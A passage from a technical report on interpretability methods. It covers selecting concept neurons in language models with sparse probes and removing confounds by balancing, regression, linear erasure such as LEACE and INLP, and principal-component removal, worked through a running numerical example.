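where *x_ij* is the activation of neuron *j* on example *i*. Moving a weight from zero to a small value *w* adds λ₁|*w*| to the penalty and lowers the error by at most about |*w*| times the neuron's covariance with the *residual*, the part of the label that the other neurons leave unexplained. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless that covariance exceeds λ₁ in size. A ridge penalty adds only λ*w*², which is negligible for small *w*, so it never holds a weight at zero.

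As we gradually lower λ₁ from a large value, the first neuron to enter is the one most correlated with the label, which is also first in the t-score ranking. (Without the scaling, it would be the neuron with the largest raw difference in means.) The residual then changes, so a neuron that carries the same information as those already selected adds little.

In case A, the Lasso selects exactly the five concept neurons over a range of λ₁. These neurons typically enter as λ₁ falls from about 0.5 to 0.3, and the first noise neuron enters at about 0.2. The confound neurons stay out because their correlation with the label is only about 0.07.

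In case B, a confound neuron enters first, at a λ₁ of about 0.6, and the concept neurons start to enter at about 0.4 on average. By 0.25, the list typically contains most of the concept neurons and a few confound neurons. This is much better than a t-score ranking, which would put 400 confound neurons first, but the output doesn't identify which neurons belong to the concept. Which of the near-identical confound neurons are chosen also depends on noise, so another sample would give a different list.

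The *elastic net* adds a ridge term, λ₂ Σ_j *w_j*², to the L1 penalty. Splitting weight between two near-identical neurons reduces the sum of squares, so the elastic net tends to select correlated neurons as a group, whereas the Lasso would pick one or two. This helps if the concept itself is spread over correlated neurons, but in case B the elastic net selects more of the confound neurons. With a very large λ₂, it ranks neurons by difference in means, as a ridge probe does.

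Ranking neurons by the weights of an elastic-net probe was an early standard method in language research. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced it, and *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) modified it slightly. Both papers call any coordinate of a layer's output a "neuron", which is a broader use of the term than in this report.

### When the Lasso finds the right neurons

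Statisticians have worked out when the Lasso recovers the correct set, mainly in work by Peng Zhao and Bin Yu from 2006. The theory assumes that the label is a weighted sum of some true set of neurons, with weights β, plus noise unrelated to any neuron. Write Σ₁₁ for the matrix of correlations among the true neurons and Σ₂₁ for the correlations between the other neurons and the true ones. The *irrepresentable condition* is

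‖Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)‖_∞ ≤ 1.

For each neuron outside the true set, we can use least squares to predict its activation from those of the true neurons. We then add up the coefficients, flipping the sign of any that belongs to a neuron with a negative true weight. The absolute value of this sum must not exceed 1 for any outside neuron. If it does, the true neurons predict the outside neuron so well that the Lasso reduces its penalty by using that neuron in their place.

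*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) distinguishes two versions of the condition. The version with a bound of 1 is necessary for the Lasso to recover the signs of the weights reliably as the data grow, and a stricter version, with a fixed bound below 1, is sufficient. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) derives the condition from the rule for zero weights above, and adds that the true weights must be large enough that the penalty doesn't set them to zero.

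In the running example, the concept neurons have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. For a noise neuron, the total is zero apart from sampling error, and the largest total among thousands of noise neurons is about 0.45. A confound neuron in case B has a correlation of 0.26 with each concept neuron, so its total is 5 × 0.26 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 0.73. The condition therefore holds for the five concept neurons in both cases, but in case B the Lasso still selects confound neurons at every useful setting of λ₁.

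This happens because the theory assumes that the label depends only on the five concept neurons and unrelated noise, which is false in case B. If it were true, a confound neuron's correlation with the label would be about 0.33, but it is 0.59. The theory defines the true set as the neurons that improve the prediction, and this includes the confound neurons because they carry information about the label that the concept neurons lack. The theory guarantees recovery of the best predictors, but in a confounded sample these differ from the neurons that encode the concept.

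The condition itself also fails when the confound is strong enough, which in the running example means agreeing with the label on more than about 91% of examples. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) warns that the condition is easy to violate, and that selection stays hard when it holds only by a small margin. A violation may not show up in the probe's performance. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that when the condition fails, the Lasso's weights can still converge to the true ones in squared distance, even though the list of nonzero weights stays wrong.

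### Searching through sets of neurons

Some algorithms evaluate sets of neurons directly, such as the greedy one that Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed in 2020. It fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the activations of each class. Because any subset of those Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, this single fit yields a classifier for every subset of neurons without further training. The algorithm starts with the neuron that classifies best, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves classification when combined with those already chosen. It never removes a neuron once chosen, and it works badly when the activations aren't close to Gaussian.

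*Adaptive thresholding*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, starts with a large set of neurons and shrinks it in steps. It trains an elastic-net probe on the set, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those and repeats. They used it to go from 256 neurons down to one. Retraining matters because a neuron's weight depends on which other neurons are in the probe. When hundreds of neurons carry the same signal, the ridge term divides the weight among them, so each looks unimportant. As the set shrinks, the weights of the remaining neurons grow to compensate.

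*Optimal sparse probing* finds the best subset of *k* neurons and proves that it is the best, using a method that Dimitris Bertsimas, Jean Pauphilet and Bart Van Parys published in 2021. For any given list of *k* neurons, we can easily train a max-margin classifier with a ridge penalty and compute its loss. We can write this loss as a convex function of the list, and a tangent plane to a convex function never lies above it. Computing the loss for one list therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every other list. The algorithm chooses the list with the lowest loss that the bounds so far allow, trains a probe on it, adds the new bound (a "cutting plane") and repeats. When the lowest loss that the bounds allow equals the best loss found, no other list can do better.

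The proof covers only the neurons given to the optimal method. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first filtered each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means, and gave only the top 50 to the optimal method. They also stopped it after 60 seconds, whether or not the proof was complete, and it often reached this limit for larger *k*. The method often needs a strong ridge penalty to finish quickly. In case A of the running example, a filter of 50 would drop about one of the five concept neurons at the typical imbalance. In case B, all 50 places would go to confound neurons, so the method could only find the best set among those. A filter of 1,024 would keep the concept neurons in both cases.

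Even a perfect search over all 4,000 neurons wouldn't return the five concept neurons in case B, because the best five-neuron list for prediction contains a confound neuron. The five concept neurons classify about 87% of new examples correctly, whereas four of them plus one confound neuron classify about 89% correctly if the new examples have the same imbalance.

### Refitting and comparing the lists

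After choosing *k* neurons, researchers usually train a new probe on those neurons alone. Ranking by t-score gives no weights for combining the neurons, so some fitting is necessary. The Lasso gives weights but shrinks them. In case A with λ₁ = 0.25, it gives each concept neuron a weight of about 0.11, compared with 0.25 from least squares on the same five neurons. Refitting removes this shrinkage and allows a fair comparison between selection methods, because each method's neurons get the same kind of probe.

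Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods this way. The table gives F1 scores on held-out text, averaged over models and properties using the best layer for each. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Selection method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
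| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

The methods perform similarly, and the fastest is nearly as good as the slowest. L1 selection is the worst of the five at *k* = 1, presumably because its largest weight was fitted together with the weights of other neurons, but it is the best at *k* = 8. The difference in means and the F-statistic score almost the same, so dividing by the spread made little difference on average in these datasets. That isn't strong evidence against the t-score, because the initial filter had already removed neurons with a small raw difference, and an average over a hundred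 properties can hide a few with a severe confound. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal method to refine and check the choice. They recommend adaptive thresholding for sweeping over many values of *k*.

The optimal method was partly a response to *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), which argued that a probe's accuracy on its top-ranked neurons mixes up the quality of the ranking and the probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired rankings with probes that had not produced them. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half of these, one type of probe did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than another type did with its own top-ranked neurons. With small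 sets of neurons, linear probes were more accurate using the neurons chosen by the greedy Gaussian method than those their own weights ranked highest.

Antverg and Belinkov also introduced the ranking by difference in means to this literature, under the name Probeless. It usually did worse than the other two methods in classification, but better when Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations. They shifted the top-ranked neurons from one class average towards the other and counted how often the model's predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed its tense, number or gender. For Spanish gender at the last layer, this happened 35% of the time after changing 60 neurons from the difference-in-means ranking, and 26% of the time after changing 130 neurons from the linear probe's ranking. However, the size of each shift was proportional to the difference in means, so for the same number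 of neurons that ranking tends to move the activations furthest, which gives it an advantage in this test.

A probe's accuracy is also a weak test of a ranking because even random neurons can score well. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, report that a linear classifier on 100 random coordinates of BERT identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 98% for the best ranking, from a ridge probe, and 96% for the difference in means. They add that scoring lists with a linear classifier favours lists produced by a linear classifier. They propose scoring each method by how far its list agrees with those of other methods, and the difference in means scored best on this measure. But agreement can't detect a confound that affects several methods. In case B, the difference in means, the t-score and mutual information would all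 agree on the confound neurons.

### What the negative examples leave out

A chosen neuron can score well because the negative examples leave out other things that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. Paper titles made up less than half of what activated it, and most of the rest were section headings. The negative examples were random tokens, which included too few section headings to affect the score.

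The compound words show the same problem, even with much more carefully chosen negative examples. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", the dataset had 2,000 examples of the compound and 8,000 near misses that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text they also responded to a wide range of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons isolated "social security" almost completely, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

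If two neurons are redundant on the dataset, the sparsest probe keeps only one, so a complete list requires removing the selected neurons and searching again. Averaging activations over a whole text is convenient for properties such as language, but it makes it impossible to tell a neuron for French from one for French nouns.

### Selection when concepts are correlated

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested probes and selection methods on data like case B, but with a controlled amount of confounding. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. The concepts were independent in the 1,007 test sentences, so a sentiment probe that relied on the domain would lose accuracy.

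The score is the correlation between a probe's output and the true label, averaged over concepts. For ordinary probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the score stayed steady until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and it had dropped sharply by 0.9. When two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions. When they don't, a few examples that break the pattern are enough in principle, although 382,459 sentences contain far more of these examples than a sample of 200 would. Results were similar when past tense was correlated with passive voice instead.

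Mueller and colleagues also repeated the comparison of selection methods in this setting, with Pythia-70M. Selection by L1 logistic regression was better for small *k*, but selection by difference in means generally overtook it between *k* = 5 and *k* = 10. This is nearly the reverse of the table above, where L1 selection is worse at the smallest *k* and better at the largest. The two studies used different texts and scores, and only Mueller and colleagues tested on data without the training correlation, so it is unclear which difference matters.

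The running example suggests one possible explanation. L1 selection avoids choosing many neurons that carry the same signal, which helps most when only a few can be chosen. Once it has chosen the useful neurons, it adds whichever others fit the remaining variation in the training data, and that may include the correlation between the concepts. Selection by difference in means keeps adding neurons that are each substantially related to the label, and a refitted probe can average out their noise. If this is right, the better method depends on how many neurons carry the concept, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

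## Removing a confound that can be labelled

Some confounds are easy to label. A researcher looking for grammatical number in a multilingual model usually knows the language of every sentence, and can use those labels to keep language from correlating with number. It is best to do this before collecting the examples. Afterwards, the researcher can still compare the classes while holding the confound constant, or remove the confound from the activations.

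### Designing the sample

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as the singular and plural versions of a sentence. Subtracting one activation vector from the other cancels the properties the inputs share, including those nobody thought to label. In the running example, 100 pairs whose members have the same value of *c* would give a concept neuron a t-score of about 7.1, and the confound neurons would show only noise. An unpaired sample with the confound perfectly balanced gives a concept neuron the same score, because the noise in this dataset is independent. In a real model, the members of a pair also share a topic, names and length, so pairing can remove noise that balancing leaves in.

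Building pairs requires a way to change only the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, point out that for most sensitive or spurious properties, nobody knows how to change the input correctly. For example, it is hard to rewrite a tweet so that only its author's gender changes. Simple pairs can also introduce a new confound. Most English plurals end in "s", so a neuron that detects words ending in "s" would separate singular from plural nearly as well as one that detects grammatical number.

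The alternative is to balance the sample so that each class has the same mix of confound values. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) discuss this for brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to predict something about a person from a scan. They note that some confounds, such as brain size, become known only after the scan, and that researchers may discover others even later.

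A researcher with an unbalanced sample can balance it by discarding examples. In case B, the scarcest combinations of label and confound have 20 examples each, so a balanced subset has only 80 examples. A concept neuron's t-score would then be about 4.5 and the best noise neuron's about 4, so one or two of the five concept neurons would typically rank below the best noise neuron. The result also depends on which examples are kept. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, a brain-imaging study, repeated its analysis 100 times, each time on a random subset of trials balanced for response direction and task rule. Snoek and colleagues found that balancing data by discarding people made classification come out better than it should have. Their simulations showed that this happened because the discarding tended to remove the people who were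 hardest to classify.

The choice of negatives matters as much as their balance. In a search for politician neurons, using both other people's names and random political words as negatives excludes both confounds. The researcher must check the candidate neuron against each kind of negative separately, because a pooled score would barely drop if the neuron also fired on a rare kind.

### Few positives and many negatives

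Researchers often have many negative examples but few positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, 2026; first presented at a workshop in 2025) tested whether a researcher with 1 to 10 positives should use all the negatives or only an equal number. They trained probes to detect spam in Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, with up to 340. They weighted the loss to correct for the imbalance, at least in their linear and autoencoder probes, and scored every probe on a balanced test set.

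Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain shrank to between 0 and 0.007. The extra negatives didn't clearly help when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. The AUROC rose by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031.

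The square root in the t-score formula, √(1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋), suggests why extra negatives help only up to a point. Adding negatives shrinks the second term but not the first, so even unlimited negatives help no more than doubling a balanced sample would. In the running example, 10 positives and unlimited negatives would give a concept neuron a t-score of about 3.2, still below the best noise neuron. So a handful of positives may be enough for a probe on the whole layer to detect an easy concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a relatively simple one, but a handful is much less likely to be enough to identify the neurons that encode it.

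Small samples also make a chance confound worse. If each example has an even chance of having the confound, five positives will split four to one or worse in three samples out of eight. With a large pool of negatives, the researcher can correct for this by picking negatives with the same split.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positives based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes started to fit the style of the generated text. If so, the generated text introduced a confound, because only the positives contained it. Generating negatives with the same model would presumably weaken this confound.

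### Comparing the classes within each confound group

The simplest adjustment is to compare positives and negatives only within a *confound group*, meaning examples with the same value of the confound. For neuron *j* and group *g*, compute

*s_j^g* = (average over positives in *g*) − (average over negatives in *g*),

then average over the groups. Groups with more examples of both classes give more precise differences, so each group gets a weight of *n*₊*n*₋/(*n*₊ + *n*₋), where *n*₊ and *n*₋ count its positives and negatives.

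In case B, a concept neuron has a difference of 1 in both groups, so its average is also 1. A confound neuron's 5*c* is constant within a group, so its difference is only noise. The class imbalance within each group makes the estimate less precise. Each group has 80 examples of one class and 20 of the other, so its difference has a sampling error of √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25. Averaging the two groups reduces this to about 0.18, which gives a concept neuron a t-score of about 5.7, compared with 7.1 for a balanced sample of the same size. A t-score of 5.7 is still clearly above that of the best noise neuron, and better than the 4.5 from discarding examples.

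The scarce combinations contribute nearly all of the error. If plural sentences are mostly French and singular ones mostly German, labelling one more plural German sentence reduces the squared error about 16 times as much as labelling one more plural French sentence. A researcher who can label only a few more sentences will therefore reduce the error most by choosing them from the scarce combinations.

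### Regressing the confound out of the activations

*Confound regression* removes the confound from the activations before any probe sees them. Snoek and colleagues describe it as perhaps the most common method in brain imaging. For each neuron, fit a linear regression of its activation on the confound and subtract the fitted part:

*x_ij* − β_j *c_i*, where β_j = cov(*x_j*, *c*) / var(*c*).

For a confound with two values, this is the same as subtracting each group's average, apart from a constant. On a confound neuron, β is 5 and the regression removes the confound entirely. But in case B it also changes the concept neurons, which never contained the confound. The group with *c* = +1 has 80 positives and 20 negatives, so a concept neuron averages 0.3 in that group and −0.3 in the other. Subtracting those averages gives the following.

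| Average of a concept neuron | *c* = +1 | *c* = −1 | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negatives, before | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positives, after | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Negatives, after | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.32 |

Within each group the classes still differ by 1, but the difference between the whole classes has shrunk to 0.64. In general it shrinks to 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between label and confound, here 0.6. This happens because the regression removes everything that follows the confound, including the part of the concept signal that is correlated with it. A probe on the five adjusted concept neurons correctly labels about 73% of new examples with the same imbalance, compared with 87% before the adjustment.

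The shrinkage does not change the ranking of neurons by difference in means on the examples used for the regression. The adjusted difference there is exactly 0.64 times the within-group difference for every neuron, including the noise neurons. But the usual t-score formula gives about 4.4 for a concept neuron instead of 5.7, because it does not account for the regression also reducing the noise. Comparing 4.4 with the usual threshold therefore understates the evidence that the neuron encodes the concept.

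Regressing the confound out of the label as well solves this, because the slope of the adjusted activation on the adjusted label recovers the full difference. A Lasso does the same if it receives the confound as an extra input with no penalty on its weight. In case B, a confound neuron then has almost no covariance with the adjusted label, compared with about 0.29 for a concept neuron and about 0.2 for the best noise neuron. Snoek and colleagues warn against adding the confound as an input when measuring a classifier's accuracy, because the accuracy will then include the confound's contribution. They also note that weights fitted with a ridge or L1 penalty don't reliably isolate each input's own contribution.

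Some brain-imaging researchers fit the regression on only one class, such as the women in a study that predicts gender. This avoids the shrinkage because only the confound varies systematically within a class. In case B, fitting on the negatives alone gives a β of about 0 for a concept neuron. Snoek and colleagues set this version aside because, they argue, it doesn't separate the sources of information behind a classifier's success. It would separate them in the running example, but only because the confound has the same effect in both classes.

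### Fitting the adjustment inside each training fold

Researchers usually estimate a probe's accuracy by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. Running the confound regression once on all the data before cross-validating biases the result.

To see why, take a noise neuron in the running example. After a regression on all 200 examples, its average over the 100 examples with *c* = +1 is exactly zero. Suppose 80 of these are in the training folds and by chance average slightly above zero. The 20 in the test fold must then average four times as far below zero. Most examples with *c* = +1 are positives, so the probe learns that high values of this neuron indicate a positive, but in the test fold they indicate a negative. With thousands of noise neurons, these errors can add up and push the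 accuracy below 50%.

Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size, which earlier work had found to correlate with gender at about 0.63. Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset gave very low accuracy, in some cases significantly below chance. In simulations, they could predict the below-chance results from the spread of the correlations between the features and the label.

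Snoek and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they estimated β on the training folds alone and used it to adjust both the training and the test examples. They concluded that no other method they tested controlled for the confound properly. The test examples still need confound labels, but these labels don't affect β. Neuron selection and every form of erasure also learn from the data, so they should be fitted on the training folds alone too.

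### Erasing the confound's direction

Confound regression requires a confound label for every example it adjusts. *Linear concept erasure* uses labels only for fitting, and produces a fixed transformation that applies to any activation vector. (The name refers to whatever property the researcher wants to remove, which here is the confound.)

*INLP*, or iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, works by repetition. It trains a linear classifier with weights *w* to predict the confound, then removes the activations' component along *w*:

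*x* ← *x* − *w* (*w*·*x*) / ‖*w*‖².

Then it trains a new classifier on the result and repeats until classifiers do no better than chance. A single step guarantees only that this classifier no longer works, and another may still recover the information.

Suppose that a confound *c* is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that one neuron holds 5*c* plus noise of variance 1, while another holds 5*c* plus noise of variance 25. The best linear classifier for *c* weights the first neuron 25 times as heavily as the second because it is less noisy. Removing the classifier's direction, called a filter, therefore deletes almost all of the first neuron and almost none of the second, and a new classifier still identifies the confound 83% of the time. The direction along which the two groups' averages differ, called a pattern, weights both neurons equally, and removing it reduces every linear classifier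 to chance.

*RLACE*, which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the repetition with a contest. One side chooses a projection *P* that removes a fixed number of dimensions, and the other chooses the best linear classifier for what remains:

max over *P* of min over *w* of the average loss of *w*·*Px* at predicting *c*.

An exact solution would be the projection after which the best classifier predicts the confound as badly as possible. In practice, gradient descent finds an approximate solution.

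Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) has an exact solution. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting a property if and only if every class of that property has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class average, and for a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. So if all the classes have the same average, no linear classifier does better than one that gives the same output for every input.

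Equal averages are the same as zero covariance between every neuron and the property. Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Write *a* for the vector of covariances between each neuron and the confound, μ for the average activation and Σ⁺ for the inverse of the covariance matrix (a pseudoinverse when the matrix is singular). For a confound with two values, the formula simplifies to

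*r*(*x*) = *x* − *a* · [*a*ᵀ Σ⁺ (*x* − μ)] / [*a*ᵀ Σ⁺ *a*].

The fraction is a rescaled least-squares estimate of the confound from the activations, so LEACE is confound regression with an estimate in place of the label. With fewer examples than neurons, least squares predicts the confound perfectly on the examples used for fitting, so the two methods give identical results on those examples. In case B, LEACE therefore also shrinks the concept difference to 0.64.

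Belrose and colleagues compared the three methods by removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Only LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but was about 100 times slower. When they removed part of speech, LEACE deleted 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and classifiers could still predict part of speech after INLP better than by guessing the most common one.

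LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used for fitting. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained and tested on that data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, which is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. With 200 examples in 4,000 dimensions, estimation error can leave much of the confound in new activations, so a check needs held-out examples.

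### Erasing the concept along with the confound

Erasure is riskiest when the concept and the confound are correlated, which is also when a researcher most wants to use it. Suppose INLP has deleted the confound direction in case B. The concept neurons still predict the concept, and the concept agrees with the confound 80% of the time, so a classifier on those neurons predicts the confound with about 72% accuracy. Because this is above chance, INLP continues and deletes the concept too.

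Kumar and colleagues prove that the damage can start even earlier. Even when the property to be removed has its own neurons, and those neurons alone predict it perfectly, a max-margin classifier may put weight on neurons for a correlated property, because this can widen its margin on the examples closest to the boundary. The first projection then mixes the two properties, and later ones can't undo the mixing. Running INLP for long enough can destroy everything in the representation. In experiments on one synthetic and three text tasks, INLP removed more of the useful features as the correlation increased, until the main classifier was guessing at random. Training a network against a classifier for the unwanted property failed to remove that property completely.

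LEACE trains no classifier, so this proof doesn't apply to it, but He et al. show that any complete linear erasure faces a related limit. Suppose the average of some linear score of the activations depends only on the concept, and is *m*₊ for positives and *m*₋ for negatives. In case B, the score then averages 0.8*m*₊ + 0.2*m*₋ over examples with *c* = +1 and 0.2*m*₊ + 0.8*m*₋ over the rest, a difference of 0.6(*m*₊ − *m*₋). Complete erasure requires these two averages to be equal, so *m*₊ must equal *m*₋, and the score contains no linear information about the concept. Any linear score that still separates the classes after erasure must therefore also shift with the confound among examples of the same class. In the table above, for example, the adjusted concept neurons average 0.2 for positives in one group and 0.8 for positives in the other.

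He and colleagues erase only the differences that the confound makes among examples with the same concept label. Their variant, TC-LEACE, needs both labels for fitting but can then be applied without them. In case B, it would remove the confound from the confound neurons and leave the concept neurons unchanged, apart from sampling error. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, trying to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost under LEACE, and the tube was about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis as it was after LEACE. Their aim was privacy, but a researcher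 who wants to locate the concept has the same reason to prefer this kind of erasure.

### When label and confound coincide

All these methods need examples where the confound and the label disagree. The table shows what happens to a concept neuron in the running example as the confound agrees with the label more often, with 200 examples in each case.

| Agreement with the label | Difference left after regressing out the confound | Within-group t-score | Balanced sample with the same precision |
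|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 7.1 | 200 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 5.7 | 128 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 4.2 | 72 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 3.1 | 38 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | 0 |

When the concept and confound labels agree on 90% of examples, the concept neurons are already hard to tell from the highest-scoring noise neuron. More data can compensate for any agreement below 100%. At 100%, no confound group contains both concept classes, so no method can separate the concept from the confound without outside information.

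A researcher who can't label the confound may still have sets of samples between which its link to the label varies, such as texts from several sources. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call these sets environments and study when one can recover the *invariant subspace*, the directions whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In their main model, the label depends on the invariant directions in a fixed way, but how strongly the label shifts the other directions may vary between environments. They prove that the invariant subspace can't be identified, even with unlimited data, if that strength is the same in every environment.

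Cases A and B could serve as two environments. A confound neuron's correlation with the label is about 0 in case A and 0.59 in case B, while a concept neuron's is 0.45 in both, so the neurons that predict the label in both samples are the concept neurons. Two samples that both had case B's imbalance could not distinguish the two kinds of neuron this way, however large they were. The within-group comparison would still work on them because it uses the confound labels.

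Zhou and colleagues' general condition for recovery requires more environments than there are non-invariant directions, which for one invariant direction among 4,000 dimensions means 4,000 environments. They note that fewer can be enough when the variation has a simpler structure, as it does here, where the confound lies along one direction. The number of examples needed in each environment grows with the inverse square of the *separation*, a measure of how differently the environments shift the non-invariant features. Halving the separation quadruples the number of examples needed.

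In a synthetic test with 20 features, of which 4 were invariant, increasing the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, which is chance level, to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard, in some cases an exhaustive search would find the right direction from a moderate sample but no fast algorithm could. These are worst cases, but in their synthetic tests the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as the exhaustive search.

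## Reducing a confound that has no labels

Balancing, within-group comparison and erasure all need either labels for the confound or several samples in which the confound's link to the concept varies. Researchers often have neither, and may not know what the dominant signal is.

A confound that dominates the activations shows up in the first few principal components, and a researcher can shrink or delete those components without knowing what they represent. But this would also shrink or delete a strong concept, so it works only if the concept varies much less than the confound.

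### Changing the singular values

The methods are easiest to compare through the *singular value decomposition*, which writes the centred activation matrix as a sum of components:

*X* = Σ_k *D_k* *u_k* *v_k*ᵀ.

Here *v_k* is the direction of principal component *k* in activation space. The vector *u_k* has one entry per example, giving its relative position along the component. The *singular value* *D_k* gives the component's size, and *D_k*²/*n* is its variance. In the running example, the confound's singular value is about 1,416, and the other 198 lie between about 49 and 77. The concept is too weak to have its own component.

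Each method replaces *D_k* with a new value and leaves *u_k* and *v_k* unchanged. In the table, τ is the median singular value, about 63.

| Method | New singular value | Confound (1,416) | Largest noise component (77) | Smallest noise component (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the top *q* | 0 for the first *q*, otherwise *D_k* | 0 | 77 | 49 |
| Trim transform | min(*D_k*, τ) | 63 | 63 | 49 |
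| Lava | τ*D_k* / √(τ² + *D_k*²) | 63 | 49 | 39 |
| Whitening | the same constant for all | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The constant in the last row is arbitrary, and the table uses 63 to make comparison easier.

### Dropping the top components

To drop the top *q* components, compute them on the sample and subtract them from every activation vector *x*, after centring:

*x* ← *x* − Σ_{k ≤ q} *v_k* (*v_k* · *x*).

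On the examples used to compute the components, dropping a component is the same as regressing each example's position along it out of every neuron. In the running example, that position is about +100 or −100 depending on *c*, with noise of about 1, so the first component provides almost perfect confound labels without any labeling. Dropping it is therefore nearly the same as confound regression with the true labels, and has the same side effect. In case B, the first component also has a small weight on each concept neuron, so dropping it shrinks the gap between the classes there from 1 to 0.64 but leaves the ranking of neurons unchanged.

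The researcher also has to choose *q*. If it is too small, the confound can remain. For example, Holmström and colleagues found that in some models the top two components contain no usable information about language, so setting *q* to 2 would not remove language as a confound.

If *q* is too large, removing the confound can remove the concept too. Suppose 100 neurons carried the concept instead of five, each with the same gap of 1. The concept would then have a variance of 25 and become the second component, and in case A dropping two components would remove about nine-tenths of the class difference. Concepts carried by many neurons are therefore most at risk. In the original example, the five-neuron concept is spread thinly over all 199 components, so dropping ten would remove only about 5% of it.

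### Components computed on neutral text

A researcher can reduce the risk of removing the concept by computing the components on text where the concept doesn't vary. Anthropic's interpretability researchers did this in 2026 when they studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with particular emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions to get one vector per emotion. The vectors sometimes also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers computed the top principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, keeping enough to explain half of the variance, and removed them from the vectors. This reduced the noise in some token-by-token results, but the qualitative findings also held without it.

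In the running example, if 200 neutral texts varied in *c* but not in the concept, their first component would again be the confound, but its weight on a concept neuron would come only from noise. Removing that component in case B would leave the gap on the concept neurons at about 1 instead of 0.64, and would reduce the gap on the confound neurons from 6 to roughly the level of sampling noise.

This requires text that is neutral in the concept but still varies in the confound. If the transcripts lack something the stories share, such as narrative style, the components won't capture it. For some concepts, neutral text may not exist. Almost every English sentence contains singular or plural nouns, so a researcher looking for grammatical number would have trouble finding text without it.

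### Spectral deconfounding

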